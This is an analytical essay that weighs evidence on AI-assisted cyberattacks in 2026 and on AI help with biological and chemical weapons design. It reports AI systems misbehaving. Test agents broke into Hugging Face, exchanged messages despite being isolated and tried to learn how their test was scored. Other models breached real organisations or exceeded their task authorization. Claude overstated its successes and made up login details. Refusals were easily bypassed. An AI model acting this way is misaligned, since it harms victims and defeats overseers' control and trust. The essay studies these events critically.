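| Open-weight model | Lag on short tasks | Lag on simulated networks | One run on The Last Ones |
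|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 4 months | Almost 7 months | About $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months | More than 7 months | $1.19 |

The same run cost roughly $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. AISI treats the networks as weaker evidence because it has few of them. But tests on them are closer to real attacks, so the longer lag there is somewhat reassuring. Safeguards hardly hindered the tests. DeepSeek's model refused some tasks, but AISI easily got around the refusals.

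A stronger open-weight model, Kimi K3, came out the same month. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested it jointly. It finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, about three months after Mythos became the first model to finish it. By then, the best closed models were finishing it in six or seven. In 41 tests with known browser flaws, Kimi K3 never took full control of the target program, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. Judging an open-weight model by when it first succeeds can therefore make it look closer to the frontier than it is.

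If the lag of four to seven months also applied to GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, an equally skilled open-weight model would arrive between January and April 2027. AISI warns that it can't tell from its estimate whether open-weight developers will match the unusually large jumps that began with Mythos. But attackers don't need models that capable to break into neglected websites. The operator in the Reuters report appears to have combined a DeepSeek model with Anthropic's Claude Code software.

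### When defenders can keep up

Defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair flaws first. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic limited Mythos to a group of defensive partners (Airbus Protect, 2026), and OpenAI's Daybreak programme has a similar purpose. AISI reports that in two weeks, its staff and several leading models found and fixed several real problems in its own research platform, including an error that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

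Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. Mythos found 10,000 critical flaws in May, according to The Next Web. If each took two working days to check and fix, the work would occupy about 90 engineers for a year. The owners of the affected computers would then have to install the fixes.

A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so a computer is in most danger between the day attackers have a working method and the day its owner installs the fix:

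days of exposure = days to install the fix − days attackers need

If an organisation takes 30 days to fix a flaw and attackers need 20 days to exploit it, its computers are exposed for ten days. If AI lets attackers do the work in one day, exposure rises to 29 days, even though the software has no more flaws than before. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now wants organisations to deal with flaws within hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. That is realistic for a phone or browser that updates itself, but a hospital first has to check that a fix won't crash its computers the way CrowdStrike's update did in 2024.

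Many security experts think familiar precautions will contain most of the threat. PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond* cites recent reports from Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and the NCSC, which find that many agent-run attacks still succeed through basic security gaps and produce bursts of activity that are easy to notice. The $5,000 campaign also relied on kinds of flaw that engineers have understood for years, according to the Ritz Herald.

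*The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) describes a dispute over the worst case. Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents, like the one that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, could hijack enough computers to take over the entire internet. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, replied that this was "not a credible warning", because Amodei had not explained how the swarm would survive or escape the police. Martin is right that the claim needs a mechanism, but a campaign could do $10 billion of damage without taking over the internet.

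Zero Energy is a better objection to relying on precautions alone, because two models got past protections stronger than those of many real companies. The NCSC's Peter Haigh says the result isn't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But such teams are expensive, and AI can't yet replace them. SecurityBrief US reports that leading models fell well short as stand-alone defenders in a security vendor's benchmark.

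Booz Allen claims that its countermeasures cut attackers' success by more than 95% in its own tests, but nobody has verified this. If a defence did that well against the $50 campaign, each breach would cost the attacker about $1,000. Many small shops would then no longer be worth attacking, but a hospital or a bank still would be.

The balance therefore varies by organisation. Defenders do best where they can inspect their own code, install fixes automatically and have someone watching at night, as large software companies usually can. Attackers are most successful against old, unmaintained systems and small organisations that can't afford a security team. Large companies are also exposed to these weaknesses through their suppliers. Cummins, one of the companies in the Reuters report, was investigating a possible attack on a website that an outside vendor ran for it.

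## How to judge whether AI caused a wave of breaches

The researcher who followed the $5,000 campaign could look inside the attacker's control software, but investigators seldom get that kind of access. They usually have only the traces an intruder left on the victim's computers, and a person, an ordinary script and an AI agent can all leave the same traces. The security company Sophos (2026) could study AI's part in one attack because the intruders' software was still on a device it examined, but it warns that the data from many other attacks doesn't show whether AI helped. It concludes that AI's share of attacks is probably higher than any vendor can prove. That is reasonable, but the same lack of evidence makes it hard to refute a vendor who blames AI.

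An attacker's use of AI doesn't prove that AI caused the breach. Suppose a gang that used to break into ten companies a month starts using an AI agent and breaks into 15. The gang used AI in all 15 breaches, but AI caused only five of them. In Khaleej Times' *Binance hack* (2026), Carsten Menke, an analyst at the bank Julius Baer, cites industry estimates that one in four malicious breaches is now "AI-enabled". Even if those estimates are right, they include breaches that would have happened without AI.

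### Misuse, runaway agents and newly found flaws

AI can contribute to a breach in three ways: a person misuses it, an AI agent breaks in without anyone asking it to, or AI finds a flaw that people then exploit or hurry to fix.

The best-known case of AI misuse before 2026 is an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. Anthropic said that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to target about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. It estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each intrusion. Claude also overstated its results and sometimes made up login details, so the attackers had to check its output. Anthropic could see the attackers' instructions to Claude, which victims rarely can, but outside researchers complained that it published little they could verify.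 The 80–90% estimate also covers only AI's share of the work, and doesn't show how many of the intrusions would have failed without AI.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, which investigated the attack independently, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. They were supposed to be isolated from one another but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face first asked a closed model for help with its defence, which refused because of its safeguards, so the company switched to a Chinese open-weight model.

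On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. India's computer emergency agency, CERT-In, has also reported that agents under evaluation "exceeded their task authorization", according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026).

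These are the clearest cases of AI causing a breach. No human attacker was trying to get into Hugging Face by other means, and OpenAI had the agents' records and little to gain by blaming itself. The incidents are strong evidence about how agents behave, but nobody has publicly reported a large loss from any of them, so they are weak evidence about how much damage agents do.

### AI-found flaws in PHP

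PHP is a programming language that helps run about 70% of the world's websites. In mid-August 2026 two firms, Calif and Google's security company Wiz, found critical flaws in it with the help of AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The PHP Foundation planned to release a fix on 22 October. On 20 October, Calif accidentally published a video of an attack that used the flaws, according to Hindustan Times' *AI-powered hackers exploit PHP flaw as Europe takes government websites offline*. The foundation brought the fix forward by a day, but by then someone had published code that supposedly worked against any PHP server.

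The European Union's response team advised organisations that couldn't install the fix to take their websites down. NDTV Profit's *Government Websites Go Offline In Europe After Critical PHP Flaws Uncovered* reports that public services in the Netherlands, France, Finland and Germany went offline on 21 October, as did several Dutch hospital websites. Many of the shutdowns were precautions. The Straits Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI uncovers flaws in code* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency gave similar advice and that government sites as far away as Australia went offline.

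The evidence that AI helped find the flaws is good, because two firms reported it separately. Wiz also says that proving the flaws were exploitable was at the edge of what human researchers could do, and that AI made it much easier (Information Age's *Govt sites go down after AI finds 'critical' PHP vulnerabilities* (2026)). Wiz has an interest in saying so, since it sells security and credits a Google model with some of the work. But the flaws had gone unnoticed for more than a decade before two teams using AI found them at about the same time, which would be a strange coincidence if AI had made no difference.

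There is much less evidence that anyone used the flaws to break in. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his network saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and then millions (The Journal's *Websites around the world go dark after critical security flaws exposed*). Yet Australia's cybersecurity agency said in its alert that it wasn't aware of active exploitation, and the PHP Foundation's director said much the same on the afternoon of the fix. These accounts can both be true, because attempts don't always succeed and many of these were probably automated searches for vulnerable servers. The Hindustan Times headline describes "AI-powered hackers" exploiting the flaw, but the article itself reports much less than that.

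AI therefore probably caused the shutdowns, because without it the flaws would have stayed hidden for longer. Calif's mistake made the shutdowns more hurried than necessary. They may also have done less harm than the alternative, since criminals with the same models could have found the flaws first and told nobody.

### The ConnectWise compromise

ConnectWise sells software that IT firms use to manage their customers' systems. In October, intruders took over the identities of several of its cloud applications and used them to sign in to customers' Microsoft accounts. Microsoft blamed Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state, and said the group had used an AI tool called ARTEX, according to CNA's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says*. ARTEX automates penetration testing, in which a company pays people to attack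 its systems and report the weaknesses they find. It works with any AI model, and its developer had published it for anyone to use.

Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) says in its summary that the group used ARTEX to "accelerate" the compromise, which is a claim about speed. Some attacks went from first targeting to high-level access in under three hours. But the campaign reached so many organisations mainly because their systems trusted ConnectWise. The attackers behind NotPetya exploited the same kind of trust in 2017 without AI.

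Some of the evidence can be explained without AI. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that the security firm Huntress saw sign-ins move through customers in sorted order, a few seconds apart, which it thought indicated "a script working from a target list". Huntress counted almost 1,000 customer systems with sign-in activity from the attackers' address, and more than 300 where a sign-in succeeded. It is unknown how the intruders first obtained the credentials or how many customers they actually compromised.

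The campaign's most quoted numbers make it sound worse than the evidence shows. Microsoft wrote that the group tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer systems at 2,900 attempts a minute. That rate matches the peak of a separate burst of more than 151,000 password guesses against eight organisations. All of those guesses failed. The fastest burst of sign-ins with stolen credentials that Tom's Hardware describes ran at about 50 a minute.

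The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) notes that another outlet quoted Microsoft as saying the group used ARTEX "to reach" those 2,250 systems, although the blog post says only that the group tried to sign in. Microsoft cautions that a successful sign-in doesn't necessarily mean anyone took data.

The FBI also says that attackers used ARTEX against ConnectWise (Yeni Şafak's *FBI warns hackers use AI-powered ARTEX framework to automate attacks* (2026)). It repeats Microsoft's figures of 2,250 systems and three hours, so its statement may be based on Microsoft's evidence and shouldn't count as fully independent confirmation. ConnectWise more cautiously says that a China-aligned group "appears" to have been responsible, based partly on information from Microsoft.

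### The Binance theft

On 29 October hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. That was roughly four times the previous record and more than the total for all cryptocurrency thefts in 2025, which The National's *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (2026) puts at $3.4 billion. Security professionals soon listed it among the month's AI attacks.

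Menke, the Julius Baer analyst, said within two days that there was no evidence AI had played a role. That was a fair summary of what Binance had published by then, but its preliminary report on 3 November described a small role for AI. According to Fakti's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* (2026), which relays the report, the intruders had spent months deceiving employees to get into their computers, and in October they used Binance's own internal AI tool to reach the machines of two more engineers. Nothing in that account suggests that an AI agent planned or directed the theft.

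The FBI attributes the theft to hackers linked to North Korea, which it also blamed for the previous record, the theft of $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Skilled North Korean hackers could evidently steal on that scale before capable agents existed. They might have found another way to the engineers' machines, but nobody outside the investigation can say how much harder that would have been.

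### What 16 security firms saw

In November, Reuters published a survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms, many of which reported increases of 30% to 100% (The Business Times, *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*, 2026). By then, people in the industry were calling October "Black October".

| Firm | October 2026 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Sygnia | Attacks tripled | October 2025 |
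| Cisco | Incidents more than doubled | Its average for 2026 |
| Kroll | Up 72% | October 2025 |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | Up by about two-thirds | October 2025 or a similar period |
| LevelBlue | Up 60% | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Up 41%, but no rise in severe incidents | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen | Up 27% | October 2025 |
| Sophos | No change, but billable hours up 23% | October 2025 |
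| Huntress | No change | October 2025 |
| GuidePoint | Five times as many calls from regular customers | Not stated |
| SentinelOne | Most incidents and requests in its history | All earlier months |
| Palo Alto Networks, Microsoft | Increases, without figures | Not stated |

Reuters also cites a blog post in which Wiz reports three times as many requests to investigate suspected breaches, and a strategist at the Japanese telecoms firm NTT who says attacks there "have been skyrocketing".

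Eleven of these firms gave a figure for incidents or attacks, and the median increase is about two-thirds. To turn such an increase into an estimate of AI's effect, one has to subtract the growth that would have happened anyway. If incidents rose by a fraction r and would have risen by b without AI, AI accounts for at most this share of October's incidents:

(r − b) / (1 + r)

With r at 0.67 and b at zero, the share is 40%. But Rapid7 describes its increase as part of a rise that has continued all year. If incidents would have risen by 20% anyway, the share falls to 28%. Part of that 28% comes from ConnectWise and PHP, where one event led hundreds of worried organisations to contact their security firms at once.

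Almost every firm in the survey sells protection against attacks or help after them, so it profits when customers are frightened. Sygnia's chief executive said that on 29 October alone his company turned away as many victims as it had from January to June, and even that claim is good advertising. A victim who is turned away will call another firm, so a single breach can produce several requests for help. This may partly explain the large increases in the two counts of calls and requests. A firm's caseload also grows when it wins new customers.

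But sales motives can't explain the whole pattern. Sophos and Huntress stand to gain from alarm as much as their rivals do, yet they reported no increase. Sygnia says one gang told a victim who was trying to pay a ransom that it was too busy and would get back to them. The survey is fairly good evidence that many firms saw more break-ins in October, but it doesn't reliably show how large the increase was.

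Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 also doubts that hackers with AI are overwhelming defenders, because the increase his firm saw came from lower-level intrusions. A few severe breaches usually cause most of the damage, so if other firms saw the same thing, the total cost of attacks rose much less than their number.

### What governments counted

Governments have less commercial reason to exaggerate AI's role in attacks. Britain's NCSC said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with ARTEX the most prominent tool. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency said the speed, scale, persistence and cost of attacks had changed, but none of the weaknesses involved were new and the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The statement may be based on few cases, since UA.News' *UK cyber centre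 reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* mentions only "several" incidents with such tools, though some of them disrupted the victims' operations.

Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) agrees with the NCSC's view. It reports that half a dozen hacking groups, including several that work for states, used the tool to speed up work they already did. According to Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late*, Amazon described one exception in November, an automated campaign against East Asian universities in which the attackers found and used a previously unknown flaw.

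Official statistics can't yet confirm the surge. The NCSC handled 80 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2026 (ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026)), down from 204 the year before (Security On Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week* (2025)), but it may have changed how it classifies incidents. During the year to August 2026, the agency's head said that Britain was still dealing with four such incidents a week, or about 208 a year (The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026)). The agency's figures also stop a month before October.

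South Korea's financial regulator counted 40 hacking incidents at 37 financial companies between 30 September and 3 November. Eurasia Review points out that the count includes every incident companies reported, and that nobody has established what part AI played in each. We also can't tell whether 40 is an increase without a count for an ordinary five weeks. AI probably played a part in some of the incidents. CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to attacks on South Korean financial firms, and Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) says that a criminal group began using ARTEX against the industry in October.

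India's CERT-In says that AI-assisted attackers made unauthorised payments through banks and payment companies. In one campaign, AI agents cut the time between breaking in and doing damage from days to a few hours. CERT-In hasn't said how much money was lost. Another Indian agency mentions losses of several crore (one crore is ten million rupees, or a little over $100,000). Even a total in the tens of crores would be only a few million dollars.

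An agent's claim that it stole a file needs to be checked against the victim's records, especially since Claude's reports in the 2025 espionage campaign included made-up successes. Amazon sets a good standard for handling such claims. It used decoy systems to collect agents' own records of their work. Some of these records described attacks on organisations that Amazon couldn't observe, and Amazon labelled those attacks as unconfirmed.

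### The outages of mid-November

In mid-November air travel across the United States stopped, a Microsoft outage disrupted email and other services, and a software problem at JPMorgan Chase interfered with banking. Although it was natural to suspect AI after October, the top US homeland security official said on 17 November that the outages came from old computer systems in need of upgrades and had nothing to do with cyberattacks. MeriTalk reported that the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, told a Senate hearing on 2 December that an improperly configured router had stopped the flights.

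The Blaze's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026) still said on 26 November that JPMorgan had "suffered a cyberattack", though it added that nobody had confirmed a role for AI. It gave no evidence against the official account.

Officials can be wrong in the first days, and they have reasons to calm the public or to ask for money for new equipment. Duffy's explanation is the more convincing of the two because it is specific and other investigators can check it, but it covers only the flights. The public has little more than a general statement about ageing systems to explain the problems at Microsoft and JPMorgan.

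Even without an official statement, an accident was the better guess. Suppose attacks normally cause one major outage in 20 and the events of October had tripled the number of attacks. Attacks would then cause three outages for every 19 caused by accidents, or 14% of the total. Such accidents are common enough. Kaseya's *The week in breach news* lists an outage at Microsoft in July 2026 that also came from a misconfiguration, and a faulty update caused the CrowdStrike failure of 2024. A wave of attacks makes people quicker to blame attackers for the next outage, but it doesn't make accidents less common.

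### Which of these events were large

A wave of breaches meets the threshold if it costs at least $10 billion or leaves a million people without an essential service for at least three days, counting only the harm attributable to AI.

| Event | AI's part | Known size | Large AI shock? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Agents did it unasked | No published loss | No |
| PHP, October | Found the flaws | Websites offline in many countries | Probably not |
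| ConnectWise, October | Sped up the attack | Successful sign-ins at over 300 customers | Not on current evidence |
| Binance, October | One step, through the victim's own tool | $6.3 billion taken | No |
| All extra breaches in October | Part of the increase | No reliable total | Unlikely for one month |
| Outages, November | None known | National disruption | No |

The Binance theft comes closest on cost, at 63% of the threshold. The loss falls to about $3.5 billion without the $2.85 billion that Binance says it and its partners froze or intercepted. The Block's *Binance* (2026) reports that the exchange also stopped withdrawals for about three days, until 1 November. Far more than a million people use Binance, so the theft would pass the other test if cryptocurrency withdrawals were an essential service, but few people would call them one. AI's share of the blame also seems small.

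For PHP, the main cost was the work of fixing servers. If five million organisations each spent two hours on it at $50 an hour, the total would be $500 million. Reaching $10 billion would take 40 hours each. The number of organisations is a guess, but the total seems likely to be well below $10 billion. Some Australian government sites came back within hours, and the reports from the Netherlands are about hospital websites, not interruptions to treatment.

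Extra breaches across October are the hardest to assess because nobody has added up what they cost. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2024, or about $1.4 billion a month. If those losses rose by two-thirds, like the median firm's caseload, the extra losses would be about $900 million a month and would take most of a year to total $10 billion. This estimate is too high because most of the FBI's total is from fraud rather than break-ins, but it also leaves out the losses that many victims never report and all losses in the rest of the world.

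A lower threshold would include more of these events without providing more evidence about AI. Britain classed 18 incidents as "highly significant" in the year to August 2025, a label for attacks with a serious impact on the economy, essential services, the government or a large part of the population (TechRepublic's *‘A Call to Arms’ as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks* (2025)). Those attacks happened before agents like ARTEX were available. It would also be unfair to add the Binance theft to October's other losses to reach $10 billion, because the theft relied on months of deceiving particular employees, while the ARTEX campaigns targeted whichever systems were easiest to enter.

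## How to assess AI help with weapons design

Attacks with biological or chemical weapons are too rare to show a useful trend, unlike computer security breaches, which security firms can count every month. The largest such attacks could also do far more harm than any breach so far. Unlike a chemical weapon, a contagious disease can spread from the people first exposed to others.

In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim says most people don't want to commit terrorism, and those who do rarely have the expertise for a biological attack. Even money and scientists may not be enough. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had both, but its biological attacks in the early 1990s aren't known to have killed anyone. Its chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed at least 13 people and injured thousands.

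Years without a large attack are only weak evidence that AI has not raised the risk. Suppose such an attack normally happens once in 50 years on average, and AI triples the rate. The chance of a decade without one falls only from 82% to 55%.

The alternative is to multiply the probability of an attack by the harm it would do. A 0.1% chance each year of an attack that kills a million people has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year, the same as ten attacks a year that kill 100 people each. If the probability could be ten times higher or lower, so could the expected toll. Estimating how much AI changes the probability is usually easier than estimating the probability itself.

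### Design tools and chatbots

Some AI systems design molecules, proteins or genomes and do nothing else. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues, at a small drug-discovery company, reported that they had set their software to seek out toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic. This is the clearest case of a plainly narrow system with a dangerous skill, but the company made none of the molecules, so it shows only that the software could propose them.

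In 2025 a review by the US National Academies concluded that no AI tool could design a completely new virus and that misuse would most likely do local harm, according to Conservative Free Press' *AI’s Next Security Problem May Be Biological*. In August 2026 Stanford University and the Arc Institute said that AI had helped compose complete, working genomes. Sixteen of the designs became viruses that infected and killed bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Such viruses don't infect people, and they were variations on known ones, so they don't contradict the review. But given its age, the review may already understate what AI tools can do.

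Chatbots are much broader, and the worry is that they could give beginners expert advice. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about what has gone wrong in difficult experiments. In April 2025, virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own fields, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% (TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*). A year later, the latest models scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

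Novices who took the test with a chatbot's help scored 28%, which is better than the virologists but well below the newest models' scores without human help. The same research produced a widely quoted claim that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate on a range of biology tasks. *Novice Uplift?* points out that their accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so they still got most answers wrong, and that all the work was done on computers.

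A chatbot could also operate the design tools for somebody who doesn't know how. More than 1,100 AI-enabled biological tools have come out since 2019. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on seven leading models. Many chose a suitable tool about 80% of the time when the question was simple, but they did worse when it described a realistic project. Most could run the two tools in the study, though not every time. When they failed, it was often because they mishandled data. More biological detail in the instructions didn't reliably help. The most capable closed models often refused tasks that looked dangerous, but open-weight models may not.

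Experts disagree about which kind of system to worry about most. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks chatbots have had a "relatively limited" effect on today's risk, according to a Greek account on enikos.gr of a *New York Times* analysis. He expects this to change as models built for biological research improve. If agents learn to run those models reliably, the distinction between chatbots and biological models will matter less.

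### Why a design is not a weapon

A person with a design still has to acquire the materials, make the weapon, test it and deliver it, so there are five steps including the design. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is the product of the chances of completing each one. The figures below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all five |
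|---|---|
| 30% at every step | 0.24% |
| 90% at one step, 30% at the other four | 0.7% |
| 60% at every step | 7.8% |

If an attack requires five steps and the attacker has about a one-in-three chance of completing each, near-perfect help with one step triples the overall chance of success, while doubling the chance at every step multiplies it by 32. A chatbot that is moderately useful throughout could therefore add more risk than an excellent design tool. The design tool matters more if design is the step that stops most attackers, but few would need a new weapon when known ones exist.

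The steps aren't independent, because someone who is good at one tends to be good at the others. Suppose one would-be attacker in ten is skilled and has an 80% chance at each step, while the rest have about 24%. The average is still 30% a step, but the average chance of completing all five rises from 0.24% to 3.4%, nearly all of which comes from the skilled tenth.

People can also try again. With three attempts at each step, a 30% chance of success rises to 66%, and the chance of completing all five steps rises to 12%. But repeated failures cost money and give the police more time, and an attacker may have only one chance at delivery. A flaw in the design can also ruin every later step, however well the person carries it out.

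### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Defenders benefit from the same multiplication. If AI raised the chance of success at each step to 60%, but controls on materials then stopped nine in ten of the people who would have acquired them, the overall chance would fall from 7.8% to 0.8%. For biological weapons, one such control is screening orders for synthetic DNA. A supplier compares each order with known pathogens and toxins, and investigates the customer if there is a match.

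In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, calls the screening of DNA orders "largely an honor system". A supplier that skips the checks may win the order. He also warns that comparing orders with known threats becomes less reliable when AI can redesign a sequence and keep its dangerous function. In 2025, Microsoft researchers showed that screening software missed many AI-redesigned versions of toxic proteins. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of those most likely to work. The researchers worked only on computers, so nobody knows how many of the missed designs would have been harmful.

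US policy has relied on federal funding. Since April 2025, suppliers to federally funded researchers have had to meet screening requirements, according to the Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. From 13 October 2026, the standard also covers sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity that don't come from a regulated organism, according to Rutgers University guidance. This is a sensible response to AI redesign but harder to apply, because a supplier has to judge what a sequence does. Eleven days before the change, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government still hadn't issued the promised guidance.

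A Senate bill introduced in January would require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers (Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). In November, new federal rules on ordering synthetic DNA drew "tempered praise from biosecurity experts", according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Screening DNA orders can't stop someone who gets material another way, and it doesn't address chemical weapons.

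### The trial of novices

The best evidence on chatbots comes from a randomised trial in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus, using harmless stand-ins. Half had only the internet, while the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous answers switched off.

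The trial mainly tested whether people could complete the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). That difference could easily be due to chance. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, says that one or two lucky participants could change the result. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead.

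The trial was too small to be informative about the core sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Partial progress is more informative because more people achieved it. In the basic task of growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Using one statistical model for all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the main test.

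The interval makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 tripled novices' success at a typical task, but it doesn't exclude a doubling or a slightly harmful effect. This uncertainty grows when a project involves several steps. In the earlier example, with a 30% chance of success at each of five steps, applying the two ends of the interval to every step gives an overall chance anywhere from 0.05% to 30%.

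Such a calculation probably exaggerates the upper end. If AI made each of three independent tasks 1.4 times as likely to succeed, it would multiply the chance of succeeding at all three by about 2.7. The researchers' own model estimated a multiplier of 1.32 for the three core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The two estimates describe different tasks, but the gap between them is a good reason not to multiply an average uplift across every task in a project.

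The trial also left out much of the work an attacker would have to do. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or join the tasks into one project. Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial. Each had a representative on its advisory board, but Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design.

The age of the models is a more serious limit. OpenAI's GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks of the trial, and today's models are more than a year newer. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials for one of the core tasks, but many of them had also requested wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination and method that could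 have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

Many people therefore failed at planning, which takes no manual skill, and the models had often given them bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. The 41% success rate among the 29 doesn't show what everyone would have achieved with better advice, because people who planned well may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But the reanalysis is a strong reason not to apply the trial's result to current models.

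### What the developers have found

AI companies have reached more worrying conclusions about their own models. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model passes the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons and use them, with potentially catastrophic results (*CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary). The second, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as past the first threshold but not the second. It also treats the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a CB-1 model and gave it the same protections.

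A company can treat a model as past a threshold without the model having demonstrated the ability in a laboratory. Anthropic first strengthened its protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training. Opus 4 was one of the models in the novice trial, which found no clear benefit in the main test. The decision and the finding can both be right, because testing whether an average novice does better is different from determining whether a danger can be excluded.

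AI models may be getting close to the second threshold. Anthropic placed Claude Fable 5 below it in June, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". That judgement matters more for assessing AI help to experts and governments than to novices, who have little reason to invent a weapon.

Outsiders have checked only parts of Anthropic's assessment. According to *SecureBio*, another unofficial summary, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio helped build several of the tests, one of them with Deloitte and Signature Science. Anthropic runs the assessment and decides what the results mean, relying heavily on the opinions of a few experts. For its later model Mythos 5.1, it let outside testers examine an early version for some other dangers, but it disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk before the release. A developer could understate the danger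 to sell its model, or overstate it to seem important or to get stricter rules imposed on its rivals. These incentives don't show that Anthropic is wrong, but its thresholds aren't independent confirmation of uplift.

A model's safeguards also matter, because a model that refuses to help adds little to the risk. These safeguards can lapse, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports one case.

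### Whether hands-on skill will protect us

Many sceptics think laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to write down. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a dangerous virus is much harder than the theory suggests. An experimenter has to work out why one attempt failed and what to change in the next.

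Recent evidence suggests that AI is still weak at deciding what to do next in research. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records from 20 real decision points in drug and genetics research and asked what to do next. GPT-6 Astra scored 40.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 40.5% on criteria based on what the laboratories had decided. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The test is small, and a laboratory's actual choice isn't always the only good one.

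*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) replies that sceptics conflate two kinds of skill: basic techniques, which people can learn within weeks, and the judgement to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years. It argues that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills. The trial partly supports this argument, since more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells. But hardly anyone in either group completed the core tasks, so a beginner who can learn each technique may still be unable to finish a project.

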